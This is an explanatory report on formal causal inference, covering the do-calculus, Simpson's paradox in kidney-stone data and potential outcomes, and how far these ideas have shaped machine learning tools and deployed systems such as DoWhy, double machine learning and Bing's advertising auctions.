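# How Far Formal Causal Inference Shaped Machine Learning Practice

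## Causal graphs, interventions and the do-calculus

Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of actions, such as the effect of a drug on patients or of a price rise on sales. Most statistical methods, and most of machine learning, estimate how variables are associated in existing data. Acting on one of the variables can change those associations, because the action changes the process that produced the data. Formal causal inference gives analysts a notation for actions and a way to state their causal assumptions, so that they can work out whether their data can answer a causal question.

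The best-known version of formal causal inference comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues. It grew out of Bayesian networks, which Pearl and others developed in the 1980s as a compact way to store probabilities. In these networks, arrows join the variables, and each variable depends directly only on those with an arrow into it. The arrows need not represent causation, but in 1993 Pearl, and separately Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, used them to predict the effects of interventions. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) set out the three rules that became the do-calculus, and the book *Causality* (2000) brought the theory together. Pearl later argued that machine learning could not reach human-level intelligence without this theory.

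Some of the material was much older, and Pearl credits its sources. Sewall Wright used structural equations in 1921, econometricians adopted them around 1940, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed in 1960 that intervening on a system means removing one of its equations.

### The kidney-stone data

The machine learning researcher Léon Bottou (Bottou, in *Confounding*) describes a 1986 study of London hospitals that compared ways of removing kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery and treatment B was a keyhole operation, with 350 patients in each group.

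| | Cured with A | Cured with B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81/87 (93%) | 234/270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192/263 (73%) | 55/80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273/350 (78%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Treatment B looks better overall, but treatment A does better on both small and large stones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because doctors avoided open surgery (treatment A) unless the stone was large, so three quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of B's. Large stones are harder to treat with either treatment. Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

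The numbers alone do not justify trusting the rows over the total, as most people who see the table do. Suppose the third variable were instead something the treatment caused, such as a complication after the operation, and the counts were the same. Splitting the patients by complication would then hide part of the treatment's effect, and the total would be the better guide. The 700 records are identical in both cases, so choosing between the rows and the total requires an assumption about what causes what.

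### Structural causal models and their graphs

A structural causal model (SCM) states such assumptions as equations, one per variable. For the kidney stones, let S be stone size, T the treatment and R the result:

S = f₁(U₁)

T = f₂(S, U₂)

R = f₃(S, T, U₃)

The U's are mutually independent noise terms that stand for everything the analyst has left out. The right side of each equation determines the left, but not the reverse. Pearl leaves the functions unspecified, so the analyst has to state which variables affect which others but doesn't have to choose a formula.

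The causal graph of this model has the arrows S → T, S → R and T → R. The strong claims in a causal graph are its missing arrows. This graph, for instance, implies that T and R have no common cause other than S. Bottou doubts this because an experienced surgeon's availability could have affected both the choice of operation and its success.

A graph with missing arrows has consequences that an analyst can look for in data, and d-separation is the test for reading them off. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. On a path, a variable with arrows coming in from both sides is a collider. A set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

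- the path contains a non-collider that is in Z;
- the path contains a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution the model can generate.

Conditioning on a collider, a variable with two or more causes in the graph, creates an association between causes that were independent. For example, rain and a garden sprinkler on a random timer are independent, and both make the pavement wet. Among wet pavements they are no longer independent, because if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. Conditioning on a common cause, or on an intermediate step in a causal chain, instead removes an association.

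The kidney-stone graph joins every pair of its three variables, so it implies no independences, and no amount of hospital records on those variables could refute it. This is common in practice. Pearl wrote that the basic limitation of the 1995 methods is that their results rest on causal assumptions that observational studies usually cannot test.

### Setting a variable instead of seeing it

An intervention, do(T = A), replaces the equation for T with T = A and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from S to T. P(r | do(T = A)) is the distribution of results in this altered model, while P(r | T = A) is the distribution among patients who got A in the original model.

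*ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018), a blog introduction for machine learning researchers, gives the example of an espresso machine's pressure gauge. The gauge reading predicts the pressure in the boiler well, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change that pressure.

A randomized trial carries out the deletion physically, since a coin toss determines T instead of the doctor's judgement. Anyone who can randomize can therefore measure P(r | do(t)) directly, without a graph. The rest of the theory is for people who cannot or did not randomize.

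For them the algebra is short. Before the intervention, the joint distribution splits into one factor per equation:

P(s, t, r) = P(s) P(t | s) P(r | s, t)

The intervention removes the middle factor, a step that Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, give under the name of truncated factorization. Summing what remains over stone size yields

P(r | do(t)) = Σₛ P(r | s, t) P(s)

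Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones, so P(small) = 0.51 and P(large) = 0.49. Then

P(cured | do(A)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83

P(cured | do(B)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78

After adjustment, the order reverses, with A curing about 83% of patients and B about 78%. Only the weights have changed. The raw totals weight each treatment's success rates by the mix of stones among its own patients, while the adjusted figures weight both treatments' rates by the mix among all patients.

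This is back-door adjustment. Pearl's general condition for it, the back-door criterion, asks two things of a set Z that an analyst wants to adjust for when estimating the effect of X on Y. No member of Z may be a descendant of X, and Z must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. When both hold,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. In one of Pearl's examples, a covariate is a confounder but also a collider on another path, so adjusting for it alone removes one source of bias and creates another. The analyst has to adjust for one more variable to remove the new bias.

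### The three rules

Back-door adjustment requires measuring the variables that block the paths. If the confounder is a gene that nobody has measured, the method fails, though the effect may still be recoverable in another way. The do-calculus is a systematic way to look for one. Each of its three rules permits rewriting an expression when a certain d-separation holds in a copy of the graph G with some arrows deleted. Below, "no →X" means all arrows into X are deleted, and "no X→" means all arrows out of X are deleted.

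Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation:

If X and W together d-separate Y from Z in G with no →X, then

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Once X is set from outside, an observation of Z is irrelevant if the altered graph separates Z from Y.

Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation:

If X and W together d-separate Y from Z in G with no →X and no Z→, then

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), do(z), w)

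Once the arrows out of Z are removed, the only paths left between Z and Y are back-door paths. If X and W block all of them, observing a value of Z and setting Z to that value give the same distribution for Y.

Rule 3, adding or dropping an action:

If X and W together d-separate Y from Z in G with no →X and no →Z(W), then

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Z(W) is the set of members of Z that are not ancestors of W once the arrows into X are removed. In words, setting Z makes no difference to Y if no open path leads from Z to Y. Ancestors of W are an exception because W is observed, and observing an effect of Z gives information about Z's causes.

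Pearl's showcase for the rules is smoking. Let X be smoking, Z the tar in a person's lungs, Y lung cancer, and U an unmeasured gene that both raises the risk of cancer and makes people crave nicotine. The arrows are X → Z, Z → Y, U → X and U → Y. The path X ← U → Y is a back-door path, and nobody can block it, because nobody has measured U. The derivation starts by splitting the effect over tar levels:

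P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | z, do(x)) P(z | do(x))

1. The second factor, P(z | do(x)), equals P(z | x) by Rule 2. Without the arrow out of X, the only path from X to Z runs through the collider Y, which blocks it.
2. The first factor has no rule that removes its do(x) at once, so the derivation goes the long way round and first adds an action. P(y | z, do(x)) equals P(y | do(z), do(x)) by Rule 2.
3. Rule 3 then drops do(x), leaving P(y | do(z)), because smoking affects cancer only through tar and an outside hand now sets the tar.
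4. What remains is the effect of tar on cancer, and there smoking itself blocks the back-door path Z ← X ← U → Y. Adjusting for smoking gives P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

Putting the pieces together yields the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

Every term on the right is an ordinary frequency, and the gene no longer appears. Standard statistical advice at the time was never to adjust for a variable that the treatment affects, as smoking affects tar. The formula holds only under two demanding assumptions, that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that the gene has no influence on tar except through smoking. If nobody measures tar, the graph reduces to X → Y with a hidden common cause, and no formula exists because the hidden cause could account for any part of the association.

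*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) also uses the rules to carry an experimental result from one population to another. If Los Angeles and New York differ only in their age distributions, for example, the effect found at each age in a Los Angeles trial also holds in New York, and the analyst weights these effects by New York's age distribution. If the cities differ in some other mechanism, the rules may give a different formula or none.

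### What completeness guarantees

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough to derive every effect that was computable in principle. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that they were, and Huang and Valtorta proved it independently the same year in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. Huang and Valtorta started from an algorithm that they had already proved finds every identifiable effect, and showed that each of its steps can be carried out using the rules and ordinary probability. They also found that Rule 1 is redundant, because applying Rule 2 and then Rule 3 gives the same result.

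Suppose an analyst has a causal graph and knows the full joint distribution of the observed variables. If the rules of the do-calculus cannot turn P(y | do(x)) into an expression free of do(), no other method can compute it from the graph and distribution alone, because two models exist that share both and still differ in the effect. The analyst would then need to measure something else, run an experiment or assume more. Algorithms can determine in polynomial time whether such an expression exists, and Pearl wrote in 2012 that, mathematically, this "closes the chapter".

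The completeness theorem for the do-calculus is strong but narrow. It assumes a known graph and unlimited data, while practitioners are usually unsure of the graph and short of data. It also concerns models with unspecified functions, so an analyst willing to assume linear equations can identify some effects that the calculus cannot.

Recent work has also found gaps in the theory. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) formally defined completeness, which they say earlier work had not done. They confirmed the 2006 result, then showed that completeness fails when the analyst has an arbitrary collection of partial distributions instead of one joint distribution. In their counterexample, a hidden variable drives X and Z, X drives W, and Z drives T. The analyst has three two-way tables, for X with Z, X with T and Z with W, and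 wants the table for W with T. The answer is unique and can be found by solving a set of linear equations. The do-calculus cannot derive it, because its rules and those of ordinary probability only add, subtract, multiply and divide, and no single formula built from those operations is right for every model. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) points out that deriving one valid formula for an effect does not settle whether another proposed formula can also be derived.

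### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. At the level of association, an analyst asks how often patients who got treatment A recovered, P(r | t). At the level of intervention, the analyst asks how often patients would recover if everyone got A, P(r | do(t)). At the counterfactual level, the analyst asks whether a particular patient, for whom treatment B failed, would have recovered with A. Data from one level do not in general settle questions at the next. A trial cannot answer the counterfactual question, because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

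An SCM can answer it if its functions are specified. Suppose U₃ is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that measures how hard a case is to cure, and f₃ returns "cured" when U₃ is at or below the table's success rate for that stone size and treatment. For a patient with a large stone whose treatment with B failed, the computation has three steps.

1. Abduction: use what happened to update the noise. B cures 68.75% of large stones, so a failure means that U₃ lies somewhere between 0.6875 and 1.
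2. Action: replace the equation for T with T = A.
3. Prediction: A cures a large stone when U₃ is at most 0.730, so the chance is (0.730 − 0.6875) / (1 − 0.6875), or about 14%.

The 14% depends heavily on the functions. If each patient instead had two independent stubbornness numbers, one for each treatment, every hospital record and every possible trial would look the same. But the answer would be 73%, because failing with B would be no evidence about A. With no assumption about how the two responses are related, anything from 14% to 100% is compatible with the results of a perfect trial. Anyone who computes counterfactuals for individuals has chosen such functions, even if they don't realize it.

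### Potential outcomes

The potential outcomes framework, the main rival to Pearl's formalism, is older. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for field experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974. The framework requires neither equations nor a graph. Each patient has two outcomes, Y(A) and Y(B), one for each treatment, and nobody can observe both. The average effect is the mean of Y(A) − Y(B).

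To estimate it from records, the analyst assumes ignorability: among patients with the same covariates Z, the treatment received is independent of the pair Y(A), Y(B). Then

E[Y(t)] = Σ_z E[Y(t) | z] P(z) = Σ_z E[Y(t) | t, z] P(z) = Σ_z E[Y | t, z] P(z)

The second step uses ignorability, and the third uses the assumption that a patient who got t shows the outcome Y(t). The result is the back-door formula again, and it gives the same 83% and 78% for the kidney stone data.

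The graphical and potential-outcomes approaches agree because every structural causal model (SCM) implies a set of potential outcomes. In an SCM, Y(t) is the value Y takes when do(t) replaces the equation for treatment and the noise stays fixed. Pearl presented the back-door criterion in 1995 as a graphical equivalent of ignorability.

The two camps disagree about how an analyst should arrive at the assumption. Users of graphs draw arrows and check the paths, while users of potential outcomes assert the independence directly, in language that Pearl calls "rather opaque". But some useful assumptions concern how individuals respond, which arrows cannot express. When some patients in a trial do not take the treatment assigned to them, the treatment's effect cannot be identified from the graph alone. In 1994, the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist identified an effect for the patients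 whose treatment follows their assignment by assuming that nobody does the opposite of what they are told.

The dispute between advocates of causal graphs and advocates of potential outcomes continued in 2019, when Imbens argued that five features of potential outcomes may explain their popularity in economics. Pearl disputed these claims one by one in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020). Elsewhere, he complains that Rubin dismissed graphs as "non-scientific ad-hockery", and concedes that ignorability assumptions "still dominate large islands of research".

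This makes influence hard to attribute. A covariate-adjusted estimate looks the same whichever tradition the researcher learned from, and it would exist without Pearl's work on graphs. A method shows the influence of the graphical theory only if it includes a step that potential outcomes do not already supply, such as software taking a graph as input or running a d-separation test.

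## What counts as shaping practice

### The promise of 2018

Pearl made his strongest claims about machine learning in 2018. In January, Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argued that the learning systems of the day worked almost entirely at the level of association. However much data they received, they could not reason about interventions or about what might have been, and so could not become the basis of human-level AI. Pearl listed seven tasks that he considered beyond their reach and that causal models had already solved. He later called the means of solving them the seven tools of causal inference:

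1. stating assumptions as a graph, which people can inspect and d-separation can check against data;
2. controlling for confounding, with the back-door criterion or the do-calculus;
3. computing counterfactuals about individual cases;
4. mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable;
5. carrying results over to new environments and correcting for unrepresentative samples;
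6. recovering from missing data when the gaps are not random;
7. causal discovery, which searches for the graphs compatible with the data.

Most of these are tasks for a statistician analyzing a data set. Carrying results to new environments was the most obviously useful to machine learning researchers, who were already working on the problem of models that fail when conditions change. Pearl wrote that this problem requires a causal model of the environment and cannot be solved at the level of association, a claim that experiments can test.

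Pearl made bolder claims to journalists. Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines* reports his example of a self-driving car that encounters a situation it has no data on and adapts instantly through causal reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl estimated that in "maybe 10 years" people would program conceptual models of reality into machines, and that after that machines would propose and refine such models on their own.

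These statements combine a theorem with a forecast. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level of the hierarchy do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Pearl told Quanta that the insufficiency of associations is "a mathematical fact, not opinion", but that is true only of the theorem. The forecast that machines will need explicit causal models to reach human-level intelligence also depends on an assumption about what data the machines get and what they can learn from them.

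In a December 2020 talk, *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning*, Pearl called the goal "deep understanding" and said that any system covering all three levels has it. He admitted that this might sound like cheating, since it makes the abilities of causal models the standard for everything else. But the definition doesn't specify how a system must work internally, so a neural network that answered all three kinds of question would qualify even if its code contained no causal graph.

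### The curve-fitting dispute

The Quanta interview also spread Pearl's best-known remark on the subject, that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". He meant this in a technical sense, since deep learning and textbook regression both estimate P(y | x) by fitting a function to observed data. Some researchers objected that deep learning tries to minimize overfitting, whereas curve fitting maximizes fit. Pearl answered that the objective does not matter as long as the system optimizes some property of the data without referring to anything outside the data. He also said he was "very impressed", because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. The limits he described did not, in his view, apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition.

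Reinforcement learning (RL) fits this description badly. In RL, an agent, such as a game-playing program, tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Ferenc Huszár, the machine learning researcher who wrote *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, called Pearl's remark an overstatement that "conveniently ignores RL". An agent that picks its own actions is collecting interventional data. In his January essay, Pearl himself had placed AI planners at the level of intervention for this reason. Bareinboim and colleagues put RL there too, and put supervised and unsupervised learning one level below.

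A year later, Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, took up the question of whether RL can predict the effects of interventions as well as an SCM can. His answer was "a qualified YES": it can for actions tried in training, and only for those. Suppose an agent has learned what happens to X and Y when it sets Z, and now needs the effect of setting X, which it has never done. If Z affects Y only through X, and no hidden cause links X and Y once Z is set from outside, then

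P(y | do(x)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z))

The right side is the frequency of y among the trials of Z in which X happened to equal x. If the hidden causes were arranged differently, no algorithm could determine the effect from the same trials, and an agent without a causal model cannot tell which situation it is in.

This considerably narrows the 2018 claim. A learner that can act needs causal assumptions about actions it has not tried, and how often that matters depends on the application.

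### Four grades of influence

A paper can contain causal terms, and even theorems, that its method never uses. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) calls the use of mathematics to impress "mathiness" and gives Adam, an algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training, as an example. The paper introducing Adam included a convergence theorem for convex problems, though it focused mainly on non-convex ones. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong, but engineers kept using Adam because they had adopted it for its results.

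Causal theory can influence a method to four degrees. The examples in the table involve a hypothetical hospital that wants software to choose between the two kidney-stone treatments.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The description of the method uses causal terms, but the method executes no formal step, that is, no definition, theorem or algorithm of the causal theory | A paper on "causal treatment choice" ranks the treatments by raw cure rate |
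| Execution | The method executes a formal step | The software reads a causal graph, finds by d-separation that it must adjust for stone size, and does so |
| Difference | Removing that step, with everything else unchanged, measurably changes the result | Without the adjustment, the software recommends B instead of A |
| Use | The method runs in a deployed system or a benchmark in wide use | Surgeons consult the software |

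A system is deployed if people outside the research team rely on its output. A benchmark is in wide use if groups other than its makers report results on it. This report includes benchmarks because they influence what researchers build.

Each grade presupposes the ones above it in the table, which causes a problem at the bottom. Companies seldom publish experiments in which they remove a component, so a deployed system may run a causal step whose effect nobody outside the company knows. The step's presence is evidence that engineers thought it worth running, but it doesn't show whether the step helped.

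An ablation removes a component of a method to see what changes. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that many papers propose several changes at once without doing one. They cite a comparison in which a series of gains credited to new network designs actually came from better tuning. With equal tuning, a design hardly modified since 1997 did best. They also caution that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method and can require too much computing. Robustness checks and error analysis therefore count as well.

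The outcome of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing step. If nothing replaces the adjustment for stone size, the recommendation flips. But if a surgeon who has never seen a causal graph suggests comparing only patients with stones of similar size, the software adjusts for the same variable and recommends A again. The graph then made no difference to the recommendation, even though the adjustment did. A graph is more useful where the usual instinct to compare similar cases fails, as with Pearl's covariate that is both a confounder and a collider.

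### Independent origin

The surgeon's advice raises the question of whether practitioners would have done the same without the theory. This question of independent origin applies at every grade, and the grades cannot settle it. Nobody can rerun the history of a field, so the evidence is circumstantial. A practice older than the theory cannot owe its existence to it. If separate communities arrived at the same method without contact, it would probably have appeared anyway. A design document that relies on a particular theorem is evidence that the practice depended on the theory. Even a practice that originated independently may have spread faster because of the theory, which dates alone cannot show.

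The answer also depends on how broadly one defines the theory. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) count any formalism that distinguishes intervening from observing as a causal framework, including potential outcomes. By that standard, much of experimental science applies causal theory. Pearl's 2018 claims were about SCMs and the tools built on them, so they should be judged by the influence of SCMs and those tools.

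### Three hard cases

Bayesian networks are Pearl's most celebrated contribution to AI. Standard probability calculations needed time and memory that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Pearl's networks made it practical for a program to conclude that a patient back from Africa with a fever and aches most likely had malaria. He won the 2011 Turing Award in large part for this work. But such a program computes P(disease | symptoms), which is an association, and reversing some of the network's arrows can leave every answer unchanged. Pearl told Quanta that he left the area because he already knew that prediction and diagnosis were "merely the tip of human intelligence". The diagnostic program therefore shows Pearl's influence but not that of the causal theory. It would reach the grade of execution if someone read the arrows as causes and used the network to predict the effect of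 a treatment.

Randomized A/B tests are causal: a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a page and compares what the two groups do. If the do-operator counts as the formal step, these tests pass every grade, because the results can change without randomization and companies run the tests on live products. But Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman developed the statistics of such experiments in the 1920s and 1930s, decades before anyone wrote do(x), and an engineer can run one with a random number generator and two averages. The A/B test therefore doesn't count as an influence of the graphical theory, though a step added afterwards could, such as a formula that carries the result over to a different population.

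Reinforcement learning is harder to place, because Pearl's school describes it in causal terms. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) write that the two disciplines evolved "with virtually no interaction between them", so reinforcement learning did not originate in causal inference. They also argue that every standard reinforcement learning setting implicitly encodes a structural causal model. This may well be right mathematically, but a model that appears only in a theorist's later description plays no part in running the system. Counting it as shaping practice would mean crediting causal inference with every system that acts, including thermostats.

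Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain how agents manage without a graph. An agent that learns online, from its own trials, has access to whatever determined its choice of action, so no confounder of action and reward stays hidden from it. Then

P(reward | action, state) = P(reward | do(action), state)

and ordinary estimation gives the causal effect.

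The equality can fail offline, when the agent learns from records of someone else's behaviour. Suppose a program learns to drive from records of human drivers who react to the tail light of the car in front, but the records omit tail lights. The light influenced both what the drivers did and whether they crashed, so it is a hidden confounder. Offline learning avoids this problem if the learner sees everything the demonstrator saw. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo began by training on the games of Go masters, and the game records showed the whole board. Schulte and Poupart add that even an online learner needs a causal model to answer hindsight questions, such as whether a player who passed the ball and failed to score would have scored by shooting.

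The ordinary successes of RL are therefore not evidence that causal theory shaped practice. They count somewhat against Pearl's claim that learning machines could not get past association. A formal step could make a difference in offline learning with hidden variables and in questions asked in hindsight, so those are the places to look.

### Changing what people notice

The grades are based on steps inside methods, but a theory can matter without adding any. For example, an engineer who has learned about colliders might be given a training set made up only of approved loans and ask for the rejected applications too. The finished system would contain no graph or do-operator, but the theory would have improved it.

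*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) distinguishes three uses of research. Instrumental use leads to a decision that people would not otherwise have made, conceptual use changes how they interpret a problem, and symbolic use lends authority to views they already hold. The policy scholar Carol Weiss held that most social research is used conceptually, through a process she called enlightenment. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, general ideas percolate through an informed public and shape how people think about issues. Weiss distrusted the comforting suggestion that truth will win without special effort, because wrong generalizations can spread the same way.

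Testimony is the easiest evidence to find. Huszár had come across the do-calculus every two or three years since an undergraduate course, and each time he put it aside as difficult or impractical. In 2018 he declared himself a "full-on believer" and called the basics almost a matter of hygiene for people who work with data. This shows that his beliefs changed, but he names no analysis of his own that came out differently. Testimony from researchers about their own influence is weaker still. Landry and colleagues studied six stages of research use, from transmission to application, with data on 1,129 Canadian social scientists, but they relied on the researchers' own reports of whether their results had influenced practitioners.

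Better evidence would come from the people supposedly influenced. A team might change its data-collection rules soon after learning the theory and record why. Someone might overturn a published estimate by pointing to an open path in a causal graph. An experimenter could teach causal graphs to a random half of a group of analysts, give everyone the same data with a collider among the covariates, and compare how many in each half adjust for it.

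Leaving out a covariate measured before treatment because it is a collider is a more distinctive sign of formal causal inference's influence than concern about confounding or selection bias. Those concerns would be poor markers because both predate Pearl. Scientists had long worried about confounding, and the physician Joseph Berkson described in 1946 how studying only hospital patients creates false associations between diseases.

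An idea from causal inference can also enter machine learning under another name. In an exchange published with Pearl's *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked about robots that learn about the world without theories supplied by humans. Pearl replied that causal modelling offers even these robots a general "template" for organizing what they learn. Bengio agreed and said he classes such templates as "inductive biases", machine learning's term for the assumptions that steer a learner. If an engineer builds one into a network under that name, a search for causal vocabulary will miss it, and the engineer may not know where the idea came from.

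## Identifying and estimating effects in deployed systems

Pearl designed the do-calculus for estimating the effect of an action from existing data, so this task is the fairest place to look for its influence on working systems. Technology companies constantly need to know whether an advertisement increased sales, whether a discount kept a customer, or which faulty machine slowed down a website. They randomize where they can, and use other methods when an experiment would be too slow or expensive or when the action has already happened.

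### DoWhy's four stages

DoWhy, an open-source Python library from Microsoft Research, puts the graphical theory within reach of ordinary analysts. Sharma and Kiciman (2020), in *DoWhy*, divide a causal analysis into four stages:

1. Model: the analyst supplies a causal graph and names the treatment and the outcome. The graph can be partial, in which case DoWhy treats all the remaining variables as possible confounders.
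2. Identify: the software searches the graph for a formula that gives the effect. It can use the back-door criterion, the front-door formula, mediation formulas or an instrumental variable, which is a variable that influences the treatment and has no other route to the outcome.
3. Estimate: the software computes the formula from data. Some of its methods use the propensity score, a person's probability of getting the treatment given their covariates. It can also call two other libraries, EconML and CausalML.
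4. Refute: the software tries to break the result. For example, it replaces the treatment with random noise, which should make the effect vanish, or simulates a hidden confounder to see how far the estimate moves.

DoWhy uses the do-calculus in its second stage, identification. Sharma and Kiciman write that it then switches to methods based mainly on potential outcomes for estimation. They add that most other causal libraries offer only estimation, so the analyst must work out beforehand what to estimate.

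DoWhy therefore performs a formal identification step, but its value depends on the graph. If an analyst marks a covariate as a collider, the step leads to an answer that the habit of adjusting for everything would miss. The step offers no improvement on that habit when the graph contains only a treatment and an outcome. The refutation tests offer limited protection, because a random placebo treatment will show no effect even if a hidden confounder has badly biased the real estimate.

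A front-door option in a library does not show that anyone needs it, and none of the company systems described below uses the front-door formula or a longer do-calculus derivation. These systems are a small sample, and companies publish little of their internal analysis, so such a deployment may well exist. Some of the systems go beyond back-door adjustment, but they use methods that economists developed.

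### Double machine learning, causal forests and uplift

Suppose an online shop wants to know how a coupon affects spending and has hundreds of facts about each customer. A machine learning model can predict spending from all of them, but an estimate of the coupon's effect taken directly from that model may be biased. To avoid overfitting, these models shrink or drop variables that add little to the prediction. A variable that barely helps predict spending might largely determine who gets a coupon, and dropping it would leave some confounding.

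Double machine learning gets around this by making two predictions:

1. Predict the treatment from the covariates, and subtract the prediction from the treatment each person actually got.
2. Predict the outcome from the covariates, and subtract that prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimated effect.

In the kidney-stone data, doctors gave treatment A to 24% of patients with small stones and 77% of those with large ones, and the cure rates in the two groups were 88% and 72%. A patient with a large stone who got A and recovered therefore has a treatment residual of 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 and an outcome residual of 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Regressing the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals for all 700 patients gives a slope of 0.054, so A cures about 5.4 percentage points more patients than B. Back-door adjustment gives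 the same difference. Simple proportions are good enough as predictions here, but machine learning is used when there are hundreds of covariates.

The method works even with mediocre predictions because errors in the two models affect the slope mainly through their product. If both are off by a tenth, the resulting error in the slope is around a hundredth. As a further precaution, cross-fitting splits the data into parts and computes each person's residuals with models trained on the other parts, so that no model predicts cases it has memorized.

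*Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) describes the method's two ingredients as cross-fitting and "Neyman-orthogonal scores", named after the statistician who introduced potential outcomes. The acknowledgements of the original paper, *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), credit earlier work by Neyman and Peter Bickel, and the biostatistical literature on targeted learning. The procedure assumes ignorability and does not use a causal graph, though an analyst could use one beforehand to help choose the covariates.

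Causal forests estimate how an effect varies from person to person. Imbens, the economist Susan Athey and the statistician Stefan Wager developed them in the mid-2010s, using potential-outcomes notation. An ordinary decision tree splits customers into groups that spend similar amounts, whereas a causal tree splits them to separate those who respond strongly to the coupon from those who don't. One part of the data is used to choose the splits and another to measure the effect within each group. Otherwise, the tree would pick some splits because the difference was large by chance, then report that difference as an effect. The forest averages many such trees.

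Marketers had reached the same quantity in the 1990s and called it uplift. A model of who will buy is a poor guide to who should get a coupon, because it picks out people who would have bought anyway. An uplift model estimates

P(buy | coupon, x) − P(buy | no coupon, x)

for a customer with characteristics x. Someone whose chance of buying rises from 10% to 30% is a better target than someone whose chance rises from 89% to 90%. The simplest version fits one model to the customers who got the coupon in a randomized test and another to those who didn't. CausalML, which came out of Uber, specializes in uplift models, while EconML, from Microsoft Research, takes its name from econometrics. Economists and marketers thus arrived at individual effects separately, and neither group needed causal graphs to do it.

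### Bing's advertising auctions

The clearest early use of an explicit SCM in a production system was at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When a user enters a query, Bing collects eligible advertisements and their bids, then multiplies each bid by an estimated click probability to get a rank score. Advertisements whose scores exceed a threshold, called the reserve, can appear in the "mainline" position above the search results. Engineers wanted to know how the system would have performed with different reserves or with a different model of click probability.

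Click logs can mislead. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that, in a sample of 4,000 result pages, users clicked the second advertisement more often when the top one had a high predicted click rate (7.5% against 6.2%). Splitting the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate reversed the result in both groups, as in the kidney stone example. The likely confounder was the user's intention, since people who want to buy something click more on everything. Nobody can record intention, so the split could not establish how the top advertisement affected clicks on the second.

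Bottou and colleagues described the system with eight structural equations. These determine, in order, the query, the eligible advertisements, the bids, the scores (which include the reserves), the set of advertisements shown, the prices, the clicks and the revenue. Unlike most users of SCMs, they knew six of the eight functions, because Bing's designers had programmed them. The two unknown functions described how an intention becomes a query and how users decide what to click.

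As in the kidney-stone model, the probability of everything that happens on a page splits into one factor per equation, here with an extra factor for the outside inputs. A new rule for setting reserves changes only the factor P(q | x, a), where q is the scores, x the query and a the eligible advertisements. Call the new factor P*(q | x, a). The expected number of clicks per page under the new rule is then

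Y* = Σ y P*(page) = Σ y [P*(page) / P(page)] P(page)

where y is the number of clicks and the sum runs over everything that could happen on a page. All the other factors cancel in the ratio, including the two that describe the users. What remains is a weight for each logged page,

w = P*(q | x, a) / P(q | x, a)

and the average of y × w over the n logged pages estimates Y*. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

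Suppose Bing had chosen the reserve at random on 1,000 pages, setting it low on 800 and high on 200, and had recorded 0.30 clicks per page with the low reserve and 0.20 with the high one. How many clicks would there have been with the high reserve on 60% of pages? Pages with the low reserve get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and pages with the high reserve get 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimate is

Y* ≈ (800 × 0.30 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.20 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.24

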